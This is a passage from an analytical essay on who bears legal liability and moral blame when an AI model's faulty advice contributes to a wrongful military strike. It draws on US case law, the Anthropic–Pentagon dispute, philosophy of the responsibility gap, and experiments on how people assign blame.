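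In an American federal court, the victims' families could not prove negligence or a defect by citing the checks added to Maven after the strike, because the rules of evidence protect companies that make repairs after an accident. The families could cite those checks to show that such measures had been feasible, if Palantir disputed that.

The state is the hardest of the four to sue. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows many negligence claims against the US government, but not those arising from wartime combat, injuries in a foreign country or officials' discretionary policy choices. Victims have therefore sued contractors instead.

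### The three conditions in Boyle

The contractors' main defence comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1988. A Marine helicopter pilot drowned after a crash during a training exercise. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing that the escape hatch should have opened inward. The military's contract required it to open outward, so the company could not satisfy both the contract and the safety duty that the father claimed under state law. The Court held that state law gives way in such cases if:

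1. the government approved precise specifications;
2. the equipment conformed to them;
3. the supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

Language models fit the first condition badly. The Court contrasted the hatch with an air conditioner for which the government specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. The manufacturer can obey both the contract and a state safety rule, so the defence does not protect it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026) repeats this example and adds that the defence generally does not cover off-the-shelf products.

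A contract for "accurate summaries of intelligence reports" resembles the air conditioner contract, because no official chose the training methods that make a model omit a date. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models dedicated to national security users, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Such a model is less like a stock product, but its maker would still have to show that officials approved the feature that caused the harm. If officials had insisted on answers of under 100 words, and that limit caused the model to omit the date, the supplier would have a much better case.

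Whether a model conforms to the contract depends on how the contract treats errors. If the contract accepts 97 correct summaries in every 100, a model that meets this figure conforms even when it produces an incorrect one. A family harmed by an incorrect summary would have to challenge the specification itself, which the government chose.

The third condition stops suppliers from gaining protection by hiding risks, but a company that tests less knows of fewer dangers and so has less to disclose. The company also only has to warn the government, not the people who use the product, so a note to the procurement office may be enough even if no commander reads it.

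### Claims that arise from combat

The closest precedent to AI advice is *Koohi v. United States*. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system tracked aircraft and displayed them to the crew, and the captain decided to fire. Relatives sued the US government and the companies that had built Aegis.

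A federal appeals court rejected both sets of claims in 1992. It reasoned that armed forces in combat owe no duty of reasonable care to the people they direct force against, even when they choose the wrong target. It held that the combat exception also protects the companies that make their weapons. A trial might have cleared the companies anyway, because the Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing while crew members reported that it was descending.

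In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), another appeals court extended this protection from equipment to services. Iraqis who said they were abused at Abu Ghraib prison had sued the firms that supplied interrogators and interpreters there. The court barred claims against contractors "integrated into combatant activities over which the military retains command authority". That wording could easily have covered a company whose engineers maintain targeting software inside a headquarters.

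The Supreme Court rejected this rule in *Hencely* in April 2026, by six votes to three. Fluor, a contractor at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, was responsible for supervising an Afghan worker who was secretly a Taliban operative. In 2016 the worker built a bomb with tools he did not need for his job, went undetected for nearly an hour and killed five people. The Army put most of the blame on Fluor. Winston Hencely, a soldier permanently disabled by the bomb, sued Fluor for negligence under state law.

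The U.S. Supreme Court let Hencely's claim proceed because the military had neither ordered nor authorised the contractor's lax supervision, but he still has to prove his case. The majority accepted at most that combat might shield a contractor from liability when its conduct amounts to the military's own decision.

The majority did not discuss *Koohi*, which may still apply to claims that challenge the decision to fire. But a judge could treat a hidden software fault, such as a model dropping dates, like Fluor's supervision, because no commander decides that the model should do this. The supplier would answer that a bad summary causes no deaths until an officer acts on it, and that a jury cannot judge the summary without also judging the officer's decision. Justice Samuel Alito raised a similar objection in dissent, where he expected Fluor to blame the military's vetting of the bomber in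 its defense and perhaps to cross-examine commanders about it.

A court can dismiss a suit against a supplier to protect state secrets before deciding whether the supplier is liable. After Iraqi missiles killed 37 sailors on the USS Stark in 1987, families sued the makers of the ship's Phalanx defence system. An appeals court threw out the suit in 1992 because a trial would have risked exposing state secrets. Using Maven's target lists and audit logs as evidence would create the same risk.

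### The Abu Ghraib verdict

For a time, *Al Shimari v. CACI* showed that foreign victims could win against a military contractor. Three Iraqis sued CACI, which had supplied interrogators to Abu Ghraib, and in 2024 a jury found it liable for conspiracy to commit torture and cruel treatment. According to Just Security, the jury awarded each plaintiff $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, for a total of $42 million. An appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026.

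On 28 August the appeals court reversed the judgment and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case. The plaintiffs had relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over violations of international law. In June the Supreme Court held in *Cisco v. Doe* that judges may not create new claims under it for violations of international norms. The ruling allowed claims only for three wrongs recognised in the eighteenth century, including piracy. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs then argued that CACI had behaved like a pirate. The appeals court rejected that argument.

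The court ended the case because there was no legal basis to sue, so the outcome does not clear CACI of the abuse. But it means a family from Minab would have to rely on ordinary tort law, which *Hencely* has made somewhat more promising. An American judge might decide that Iranian law governs the claim, just as Alito feared that Afghan law might govern Hencely's. The family would also have to connect the deaths to a fault in a product whose records they cannot see.

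### Criminal liability and other legal systems

The International Criminal Court cannot try a company, because Article 25 of the Rome Statute limits it to natural persons. It could in principle try an executive or an engineer for aiding a war crime, but only if that person meant to facilitate the crime, as with acquisition officials. Selling targeting software for profit is not enough. The Yugoslavia tribunal required only that the person knew their help assisted the crime.

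Courts have convicted suppliers who knew their products would be used to commit crimes. In 1946 a British military court sentenced two men to death for supplying the poison gas Zyklon B to concentration camps, knowing that the SS used it to kill people. It acquitted a technician from the same firm who had no influence over the supply. Dutch courts later convicted the trader Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government chemicals for making mustard gas.

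A developer who knows that a model omits the date from 2 percent of its summaries knows of a risk of accidents, which is very different from knowing that it is aiding a crime. If the officers using the model commit no crime, there is also no crime for the developer to aid. This would change if the developer learned that officers were using the system to find civilians and kept improving it for them. Scharf and Bazzy's proposal to treat developers as commanders would be hard to apply here, because a company that cannot see how a headquarters uses its model hardly has effective control over anyone there.

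National laws differ on whether a company can commit a crime. French and Dutch prosecutors can charge one, and France's highest court has allowed the cement maker Lafarge to be charged with complicity in crimes against humanity over payments to armed groups in Syria. German criminal law applies only to people, though the authorities can fine companies.

Civil law varies too. The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Judges may presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove one, which would help people harmed by an opaque model. The directive may not help victims of a strike abroad, because European choice-of-law rules could require courts to apply another country's law.

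In Britain, the Supreme Court read combat immunity narrowly in *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013). It let soldiers' families pursue claims that the ministry had failed to equip tanks with technology to prevent friendly fire. The judges distinguished decisions made under fire from choices about equipment made long before a battle. That distinction would help a claim about faulty software, though the defendant in *Smith* was the ministry, not a manufacturer.

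### Contracts and the Anthropic dispute

A contract can determine who ultimately pays, but it cannot take away the rights of victims who never signed it. The US government can agree to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work without settling who was at fault. Contractors were preparing to reconsider risk and pricing after *Hencely*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026).

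Suppliers also set usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon as "a purely contractual limit". The company cannot enforce it technologically. Claude Gov records risk scores for users' requests, but Anthropic cannot read them. A supplier with so little information is unlikely to have the knowledge that a criminal charge requires, or to notice a dangerous pattern of use and warn about it.

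In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails that the company did not consider the model safe for either use. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. About an hour before the deadline, President Trump issued an order to stop using its products. Hegseth then designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws that let the government exclude suppliers that might sabotage or manipulate its systems.

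Two courts have since reached opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled for Anthropic on almost all its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for public criticism. On 25 September a divided appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law. The majority held that a company can be a risk without hostile intent, because what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

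CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that the ruling creates uncertainty for every technology company that sells to the military. Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk by being willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November.

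Neither of the disputed restrictions applies to an officer who asks a model which warehouse to strike and then decides. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon already permitted foreign intelligence analysis. The dispute matters for this kind of advice mainly because it affects whether suppliers will dare to set any limits.

### Do usage limits protect the supplier?

A usage limit can protect a supplier by showing that the customer went beyond the intended use. It can also serve as the warning that *Boyle* requires. If the Pentagon put Claude in an autonomous weapon and the weapon killed the wrong people, Amodei's emails would be strong evidence for Anthropic, because officials would have gone ahead despite a specific written warning.

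The same limit can hurt the supplier, because a company that forbids a use on the grounds that its model is unreliable has put in writing that it foresaw the danger. If the company keeps sending updates after it learns that a customer is ignoring the limit, a jury may ask why it did not stop. Lawyers for victims could also argue that a company with the power to forbid a use has some control over that use, and therefore some duty to the people endangered by it.

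A specific limit probably reduces the supplier's exposure, because the danger would often be foreseeable even without the limit, and silence about a known fault would look worse. But most of the protection comes from the warning rather than the power to refuse. Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government, objects in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the military faces operational uncertainty if a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful uses. His concern is fair. A supplier could avoid this problem by accepting all lawful uses and giving the military the model's error rate for each task.

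A supplier's sales promises can undo the protection it gets from a warning. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) describes the company's focus on civilian protection as it anticipates a divided Washington. If a supplier advertises that its software finds schools on target lists, a small-print warning that the software often misses them will be much less convincing.

### One wrong recommendation, three causes

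In each version below, the model ranks Warehouse 6 first and labels it "active military storage", the commander approves, and forty people die.

**A known defect.** Before delivery, the developer's tests found that the model dropped the date from 40 of 2,000 summaries, or 2 percent, and the company told nobody. At that rate, a headquarters that produces 500 summaries a day should expect 10 of them to be undated. Because it gave no warning, the developer fails the third condition in *Boyle* whatever the specifications were, and after *Hencely* it cannot rely only on the deaths having happened in a war. This is the strongest civil case of the three. The staff could still be at fault for not opening the source, but they had less reason to suspect a problem.

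Someone at the customer agency that owns the database reloaded the nine-year-old entry without reviewing it, and reloading gave the entry last month's date. The model accurately repeats both the label and the date. The developer did what the contract required, and the agency is at fault. The platform builder could share liability only if it had agreed to compare entries with recent images but didn't, or if it knew that reloading a record gave it a false date.

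**Use against a written warning.** Suppose the supplier's manual forbids using this version of the model to rank targets, because it favours sites with long records over sites with recent ones, and an officer asks for a ranking anyway. If the warning reached the buyer, the supplier is well protected, and an inquiry would focus on the officer and on whoever failed to pass the warning on. The supplier is less protected if its engineers added a "rank targets" button, because they would have built a feature for the use the manual forbids.

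Real cases will often combine these causes, and the military's immunity then affects how much victims receive. Suppose a jury sets the damages at $10 million and assigns 30 percent of the fault to the supplier and 70 percent to the military. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the families collect $3 million, because they can't sue the military for the rest. In a state that lets victims recover the full amount from any party at fault, the supplier might have to pay all $10 million.

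### Should suppliers answer for more?

Supporters of wider liability can point out that a developer that finds a fault can fix it for every headquarters, whereas each commander sees a few odd answers at most. The developer also holds the test results. If it faces no liability, victims bear the losses from a hidden fault, and the blame tends to fall on an officer who could not have known about it. The prospect of damages would give companies a reason to test their models and disclose what they find, as long as the law also penalised them for failing to look for faults.

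Opponents reply that the armed forces choose the targets, own the data and can refuse the advice. A company that cannot see classified operations can do little to prevent misuse. It will add the expected cost of lawsuits to its prices, so taxpayers will pay for much of the liability, and some careful companies may stop selling to the military. Lawyers might also add warnings about every possible failure, and a 300-page manual of them would protect the supplier but give a commander almost no useful information.

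These objections are persuasive against making suppliers pay for every wrongful strike in which their software played a part, but much weaker against holding a supplier liable for a serious fault that it knew about and hid from its customer. Hiding the fault involves no military decision, and the supplier could have avoided liability by sending the customer the test results.

Congress could also change who pays first. As the U.S. Supreme Court noted in *Hencely*, Congress has already passed laws that direct certain lawsuits away from contractors, including those who worked on atomic weapons tests. A similar law could let families claim from the government, which would then recover the money from any supplier that had hidden a fault. The government, unlike the families, can see the logs and the contract. But Congress would also have to lift the exceptions that keep the government immune from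 claims over combat and injuries abroad. Otherwise, families would lose a possible claim against the supplier and still be unable to sue the government.

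## Judging moral blame when the model's reasoning cannot be inspected

Government compensation for the families after the Warehouse 6 strike would not determine whether anyone deserves moral blame. Blame can differ from legal liability, so an officer who commits no offence may still deserve it, and a company that loses a lawsuit may not. It depends on what people knew and what they could do, and it is hard to say what a commander knew when nobody can inspect the reasoning behind the model's advice.

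### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an act only if they had control, meaning they could choose freely among real alternatives, and knew the facts that mattered.

A commander who receives a recommendation normally has control, because they can refuse it, delay or ask for more information. Blame also requires knowledge, which is harder to establish. When a staff officer writes an estimate, the commander can follow the argument from the reports to the conclusion and may notice a weak step. The commander cannot inspect a model's actual reasoning, and the reasons it writes out are unreliable evidence of how it reached its answer. The commander knows what the model recommends and may know how often it has been right, but does not know why it chose a particular target.

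Ignorance is an excuse only if the person is not to blame for being ignorant. A driver who did not know his brakes were worn has an excuse if a garage passed them last week, but not if he ignored the grinding for a month. Hidden reasoning therefore does not excuse a commander who could have learned the important fact in another way. For example, a commander does not need to understand how the model weighed twelve passages to find out that families are sleeping in a warehouse.

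### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines break the usual link between control and blame. Normally the operator is responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible for one that does not. A machine that changes its own rules while in use fits neither case. He gives the example of a lift system that learns the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, at great cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the system had altered its own settings since leaving the factory.

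In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. He argues that no one can fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyer of such risks, and they cannot control what an autonomous system later chooses. The commander who sent the aircraft did not choose the target. The machine cannot deserve punishment because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares it to a child soldier, who acts independently but is not fully responsible. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because an army owes it to its enemies and to the relatives of the dead that someone can fairly answer for each death.

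Only some of the premises survive when a person makes the decision:

| Premise | Does it hold when a commander acts on a model's advice? |
|---|---|
| People deserve blame only for what they could control and foresee. | Yes |
| The machine chooses the target and attacks by itself. | No, the commander decides. |
| Nobody can inspect or predict how the machine reaches its output. | Partly. The reasoning is hidden, but tests can show how often the output is wrong. |
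| A machine cannot deserve blame. | Yes |
| A just war requires someone who can fairly answer for each death. | Yes, for those who accept it, and the commander is an obvious candidate. |

Matthias would object to the answer about tests. He dismisses error statistics because the fact that 97 percent of lifts run almost perfectly does not guarantee that this one will. That is true, but blame does not require a guarantee. People who know the error rate know how large a risk they are taking, and they can deserve blame for taking it. The drift that worried Matthias is also less of a problem with most language models, which stay the same between updates.

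Matthias also considers having an expert check every output, but objects that people build such machines for places that have no expert. A headquarters does have experts, unless it removed its analysts when it adopted the model.

Sparrow accepts that human approval avoids his problem for now, but he thinks a version of it returns when people rely heavily on what an AI tells them. His example is a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. He asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the display is wrong. A commander given a model's recommendation is in a similar position, though usually with more time. The commander is clearly responsible for deciding to strike, but it is less clear who is to blame for the false belief behind that decision.

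### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

One reply is that the blame belongs to whoever chose to use the system. Wood (2024) argues that even with autonomous weapons, at least one person is almost always responsible for the decision to deploy them and for everything that follows from it. Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, also rejects Sparrow's view and holds that our ordinary moral understanding of war is enough to assign blame for wrongful killings by such weapons.

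A drunk driver is to blame for a crash, even though he cannot steer properly when it happens, because he chose to drink. Similarly, a chief of staff who approved a language model without asking for its test results can be to blame months later for an error those results would have revealed.

Tracing blame back to an earlier choice works less well when that choice was careful. Suppose testers checked 2,000 summaries for missing dates and found none, but the model dropped a date in its first week of service. The decision to approve the model was sensible, even though it turned out badly.

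A death for which nobody is to blame may not be a responsibility gap. The Oxford philosopher Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, holds that some person or institution is always responsible for using a system, but that nobody may be to blame for a mistaken killing if the risk was low enough and the expected good justified it. Matthias himself accepts that nobody is at fault when a technician loses a remote-controlled Mars vehicle in a sandstorm. Sparrow also allows for accidents and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible. A death without a culprit is therefore a responsibility gap only if blame seems deserved.

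Tracing can also lead to many people. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility for autonomous weapons. This is sensible, but each person's share may be small. If ten officials each skipped a minor check, each deserves mild blame, and a critic cannot assign their combined blame to the most senior.

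Other gaps in responsibility can remain after someone is found culpable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish a gap in culpability from gaps in moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Moral accountability includes being able to explain an act to the people it harmed. A family could learn who approved the strike on their shelter and still not learn why the model ranked it first. The commander should at least be able to explain why they trusted the model, and if they cannot, they were probably at fault for trusting it.

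### Accepting responsibility in advance

An armed force could ask people to accept responsibility beforehand instead of looking for fault afterwards. Filler writes that the US Navy relieves a captain of command when negligence causes a collision, even if she was asleep in her cabin, because command and responsibility cannot be separated. In the literature on military robots, Oimann and Salatino (2025) mention a similar idea called "blank check" liability, in which people hold themselves responsible for whatever the robots do.

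Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard want individuals to accept moral responsibility voluntarily, rather than bear it because of their rank. In what they call a "moral gambit", people who design, develop or use an autonomous weapon know that it may do things nobody can predict. They go ahead in the hope that nothing goes wrong, and accept moral responsibility if it does. They need full information about the risks, and nobody may order them to accept it. Taddeo and Blanchard limit the gambit to non-lethal systems, so it could not justify letting a machine choose whom to kill.

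An officer who volunteers to accept blame for a system's errors can give the families someone to question, and the practice may make people more careful before they approve a system. But accepting blame is different from deserving it. A colonel who announces that every error in the headquarters is his fault does not become guiltier by saying so, and a captain who deliberately deleted a warning remains just as guilty. Volunteering is also difficult in an army, because an officer has little free choice when superiors have chosen the model, set the tempo and cut the staff.

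Blame can also make officers too cautious. If they expect blame for using a system but none for leaving it off, they may leave it off even when it would save lives. A promise to answer for the outcome works best when it covers specific duties, such as reading the test results and withdrawing the model if it starts to fail.

### Command responsibility as a moral model

In law, command responsibility applies when subordinates commit crimes, so it does not fit software. It might still be a good moral model. A commander is partly to blame for harm that proper supervision of subordinates would have prevented, and the same could be true of a commander who supervises a machine.

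Ann-Katrien Oimann and Adriana Salatino, of Belgium's Royal Military Academy, examine this idea for autonomous weapons. They find it plausible in theory but have several doubts. A machine can't be blamed, and it is unclear whether the share of blame that a human subordinate would bear passes to the commander instead. They separate responsibility for deploying a machine, which a commander can bear, from responsibility for the particular outcome, part of which seems to belong to nobody. They call this part "residual responsibility".

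Commanders who act through a machine may have a weaker sense that they caused the result, as experiments suggest people do when they act through others. If an army treats the machine as a subordinate, its superiors can also use it as a scapegoat. They might then delegate more to machines because doing so makes it easier to escape punishment.

Oimann and Salatino do not think these doubts defeat the model, because people can be responsible without feeling responsible. They point out that the dispute over Yamashita's conviction was about what he knew and controlled, not what he felt.

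Blame that no one bears is less troubling than it looks. The worry about it depends on assuming that a killing carries a fixed amount of blame, so that any share a human would have borne must go somewhere. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp reject this assumption, according to Oimann and Salatino, and they seem right. When a falling tree kills someone, for example, nobody looks for the blame that a murderer would have deserved.

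The scapegoating worry is more serious for a headquarters. A language model that only advises is a poor match for a subordinate, since the commander gives the order. Treating it as a subordinate would let commanders describe their own decisions as somebody else's mistakes. The useful part of the comparison is the duty to supervise. A commander who has seen three summaries with missing dates and lets the staff carry on unchanged is to blame when a fourth such summary gets people killed.

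### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish fears that the wrong person will take the blame, whereas Matthias and Sparrow fear that nobody will. In what she calls a moral crumple zone, the person nearest the machine takes the blame for an accident they had little control over. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

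Simpson imagines an extreme case in which a ship's defence system has to hit 1,000 incoming drones within five seconds and fires only while an operator holds down a button. The operator formally approves every shot but can't judge any of them. Simpson calls this arrangement exploitative because it lets the military blame an individual for an unlawful strike and avoid blame as an institution.

In a headquarters, an intelligence officer who must clear forty drafts in an hour is at greater risk of unfair blame than the commander. The officer can hold back a draft only by falling behind, and may never have seen the model's error rates. The commander can usually slow the work or ask for more staff. It is therefore fairer to blame the commander for the pace than to blame the officer for errors missed because of it.

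An institution worried that no one will be held responsible may feel it must name someone, and choose whoever clicked "approve". That person can become a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for an outcome they had little control over. Before blaming them, an inquiry should ask what they could have done differently with the information and time they had, and what would have happened to them if they had refused. If they could have done almost nothing differently, most of the blame lies with whoever designed the job.

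Lack of time is a limited defence for an officer who passes on a draft without checking it. The officer can usually still be honest about this by marking the draft as unchecked, which takes a few seconds.

### Experts whose reasoning is also hidden

Commanders have always relied on people whose reasoning they could not follow. An experienced image analyst may say there is a launcher under a row of trees but be unable to explain how she can tell. Matthias remarks in a footnote that we cannot look into other people's heads either, and that examinations and psychological tests exist for that reason. So hidden reasoning alone does not make it wrong to trust a model, any more than it makes it wrong to trust an analyst.

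A track record is one reason to trust a model or an analyst. The model may have the better record, because testers can give it thousands of cases with known answers, while an analyst might have thirty confirmed finds in a career. But a run of clean tests can miss a rare error, and a record applies only to similar cases. Simpson points out that training never involves the real enemy, who adapts once the war starts, so the need for trust recurs. This applies to analysts too, but an analyst may notice that the enemy has changed its habits and say so.

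An honest analyst who is asked how she knows a building is empty may realise that she only assumed it. A model's account of its own reasoning is much less useful, so the commander has to have someone check the sources or rerun the request with the doubtful record removed. That takes longer than questioning an analyst, and few commanders could do it alone.

The analyst can also be held accountable for her advice. She can lose her post or her colleagues' respect, and she may have to live with knowing that people died because of her, so she has a reason to admit doubt. Nothing comparable happens to a model. Its developers can train it to express doubt, but a commander needs test results to know whether they succeeded. Fear of punishment can also make people hide their doubts, so accountability helps only in a headquarters that doesn't punish officers for saying "I don't know".

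A human analyst is answerable for her reports, and this affects how blame is divided. If she lies about what she saw, much of the blame for the resulting strike moves to her. If a model produces the same false statement, no blame moves to the model, though some may go to a developer who knew of the fault and hid it. A commander who trusts a model as much as an equally accurate analyst therefore loses the safeguard of answerability, and should compensate with more outside checks.

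### Advice that is valuable because nobody can follow it

In 2016 AlphaGo, a program made by the AI company DeepMind, played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to the expert commentators, but it helped AlphaGo win the game. AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000.

Simpson expects models' military advice to show the "unpredictable brilliance" already seen elsewhere. A model might recommend sending a tank into a town where any trained officer would send infantry. Its reasoning might be that the enemy has no infantry nearby and the tank can reach a vital bridge before the defences are ready. The commander can't see this reasoning and thinks the plan reckless. But a commander who accepts only advice they would have thought of themselves gains little from the model.

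Simpson concludes that a commander who follows the rules for using an approved system is not to blame if its advice turns out badly. The commander can judge only the system's general reliability, and that is mainly the job of those who tested and authorised it, so any blame falls on them. The commander also deserves no praise for a victory. Simpson also argues that commanders have a duty to follow the advice if the armed forces know that doing so achieves their objectives better and with less risk to soldiers and civilians.

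This argument is convincing for the tank, as long as the system has been shown to work, but much less convincing for Warehouse 6. Nobody can check beforehand a prediction that a surprising manoeuvre will succeed, but the commander can often look for evidence of a present fact, such as whether families are in a building tonight, without understanding the model. Even a brilliant plan can depend on a false statement, so approval of the system does not excuse a commander from checking the statements on which civilian lives depend.

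A system can also earn trust more easily in Go than in war. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned from 4.9 million games against itself. AlphaGo's designers had to give it only one goal, to maximise its chance of winning, so it would take a 90 percent chance of a narrow win over an 89 percent chance of a crushing one. In war, someone has to decide how much weight a plan should give to civilian deaths. If the reasoning is hidden, the commander may not see that a plan looks brilliant only because it moves the danger from soldiers to nearby civilians, but the commander remains responsible for asking who bears the risk.

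### When refusing the tool is also a choice

A commander who rejects the model may still be morally at fault. Filler argues that a commander who chooses a familiar but less precise human process over a more precise and tightly constrained AI tool accepts avoidable harm "for the sake of moral safety". He calls this a form of dirty hands, the philosophers' term for wrongdoing that a leader cannot fully avoid whichever option they choose.

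Suppose staff working alone wrongly approve 20 civilian sites in every 1,000 targets, and staff working with a model approve 12. A commander who refuses the model out of distaste for machines exposes eight more civilian sites to attack for every 1,000 targets. The people in them could fairly complain that the commander put personal comfort ahead of their lives.

The complaint depends on knowing that the figures hold for this war. Filler describes the AI option as "less proven", which is why the choice is hard. He also says that a simple, predictable system may be ethically better than an advanced one that nobody understands. These two statements are consistent only if "better" means shown to be better in conditions like the present ones. A commander who refuses a tool because nobody has tested it on local buildings is being careful, unlike one who refuses to look at the test results.

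Filler's claim that every available path causes harm is too strong. A commander can use the model to search for mistakes while analysts continue their own work, and can sometimes postpone the strike. A commander is most clearly to blame for refusing to use the model when it is ready, its record is good, and the commander is determined to attack with or without it.

### Two commanders, one recommendation

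Suppose two commanders in different sectors, Colonel Adler and Colonel Brandt, receive the same recommendation from the same model, which describes a disused grain store as holding ammunition. Neither can inspect the model's reasoning, and each has four hours to decide.

Adler has an analyst open the sources, obtains an image from that afternoon and asks an aid agency whether anyone is living nearby. He finds no sign of civilians and approves the strike. Brandt reads the recommendation and approves it within a minute. In both places a family moved into the store after dark, too late for Adler's checks to reveal it, and each strike kills six people.

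To compare the risks they took, assume that 5 percent of such stores have people inside, and that Adler's checks detect 80 percent of those cases and never raise a false alarm. After clear results, the chance that people are inside is

(0.05 × 0.20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95) ≈ 0.01

Adler therefore took a risk of about 1 percent, while Brandt took a risk of 5 percent that he could easily have reduced. Both had control and lacked the same fact. Adler's ignorance is blameless because he made a serious effort to find out. Brandt is to blame for his ignorance because he made no such effort, even though it would have failed.

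It is harder to say whether Brandt is to blame for the six deaths or only for his carelessness. He can truthfully say that checking would have changed nothing. That defence would fail if the afternoon image had shown laundry hanging outside the store, because checking would then have saved the family. On the facts as given, it seems fairest to blame him for carelessly risking people's lives, and not to claim that his failure to check caused the deaths.

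A third commander, Colonel Costa, also approves within a minute, but in this case the grain store is empty. Costa and Brandt behaved identically, yet most people would find it natural to condemn Brandt more harshly. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this moral luck in 1976. It occurs when we judge people partly by results they did not control. Some philosophers think this is a mistake, and that Brandt and Costa deserve the same blame. Others think that people who risk lives are responsible for the deaths that result, so Brandt deserves more blame.

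The first view is more plausible about how badly each man behaved. The second is right that Brandt owes a family's surviving relatives something that Costa does not owe anyone. Adler also owes the relatives an honest account and whatever help he can give, though he does not deserve blame. His position resembles that of the lorry driver Williams described, who kills a child through no fault of his own and rightly feels a regret that a bystander would not.

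Brandt would have a better defence if he had known beforehand that the model had been wrong in only 1 percent of several thousand similar cases in the same region. His quick approval would then have rested on about as much evidence as Adler's slow one. A commander who cannot inspect the model's reasoning can justify trusting it by studying the model before the operation or by checking its conclusion during the operation, but Brandt did neither.

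Costa also did neither, but an inquiry that opens only after civilians die will not examine his conduct. To prevent another case like Brandt's, a headquarters has to review quick approvals that ended well.

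## How people assign blame when an AI system gave advice

The members of an inquiry or a court-martial already know that civilians died when they judge the commander, and they often know whether the model's advice was right. Researchers have run experiments on how observers divide blame for an outcome among the people, organisations and machines involved. Most of the cases in these experiments come from banks and hospitals, and the results cannot settle who deserves blame. In the medical experiments, people usually judged a doctor more harshly for rejecting correct AI advice than for following wrong advice.

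### Advice from an AI and advice from a person

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) tested whether people punish someone less for a choice made after receiving advice. Sixty participants chose between keeping 100 points, worth £4, and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a carbon-offset charity. Some first read advice, written by GPT-4 or another person, that recommended the selfish or the generous option.

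A representative sample of 633 American adults then judged these choices. They learned who had written the advice and which option it favoured, but did not read it. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on punishment, and each point spent took three from the decision-maker. Evaluators lost money by punishing, so their answers reflected their willingness to pay for punishment as well as their opinions.

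Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points on people who had chosen selfishly without advice. They spent about one point less if the person had followed selfish advice, whether it came from the AI (4.33) or a human (4.35). They spent more if the person had ignored generous advice, and again the source made no clear difference (6.03 for the AI, 6.21 for a human). The experiment was large enough that it would very probably have detected a one-point difference between the sources.

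Evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale from 0 (the decision-maker was fully responsible) to 100 (the adviser was fully responsible), with 50 meaning they shared it equally. When decision-makers followed generous advice, the average was 37.5 for a human adviser and 35.0 for the AI. When they followed selfish advice, the averages were 37.8 and 35.7. Evaluators assigned slightly more responsibility to a human adviser than to the AI, a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation. In every condition, they held the decision-maker mainly responsible.

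The responsibility measure was exploratory, so another study needs to confirm the result. Evaluators also had to divide a fixed amount of responsibility, while the punishment question concerned only the decision-maker. This difference may explain why the source of the advice affected one answer but not the other.

A more basic difference between the experiment and a wrongful strike is that the decision-makers in the experiment knew exactly what their choice would do. The experiment is therefore relevant to an officer who says a machine encouraged a wrong act, but much less relevant to one who received false information about a building.

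### When a person and an AI share the work

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) found a larger shift of responsibility towards the human. Across four studies, 1,801 participants considered a scenario in which a bank employee processed loans with either an AI system or a colleague. An audit then attributed an error to the team, such as discriminating against applicants or falsifying their financial details. The scenario did not reveal which of the two had made the error.

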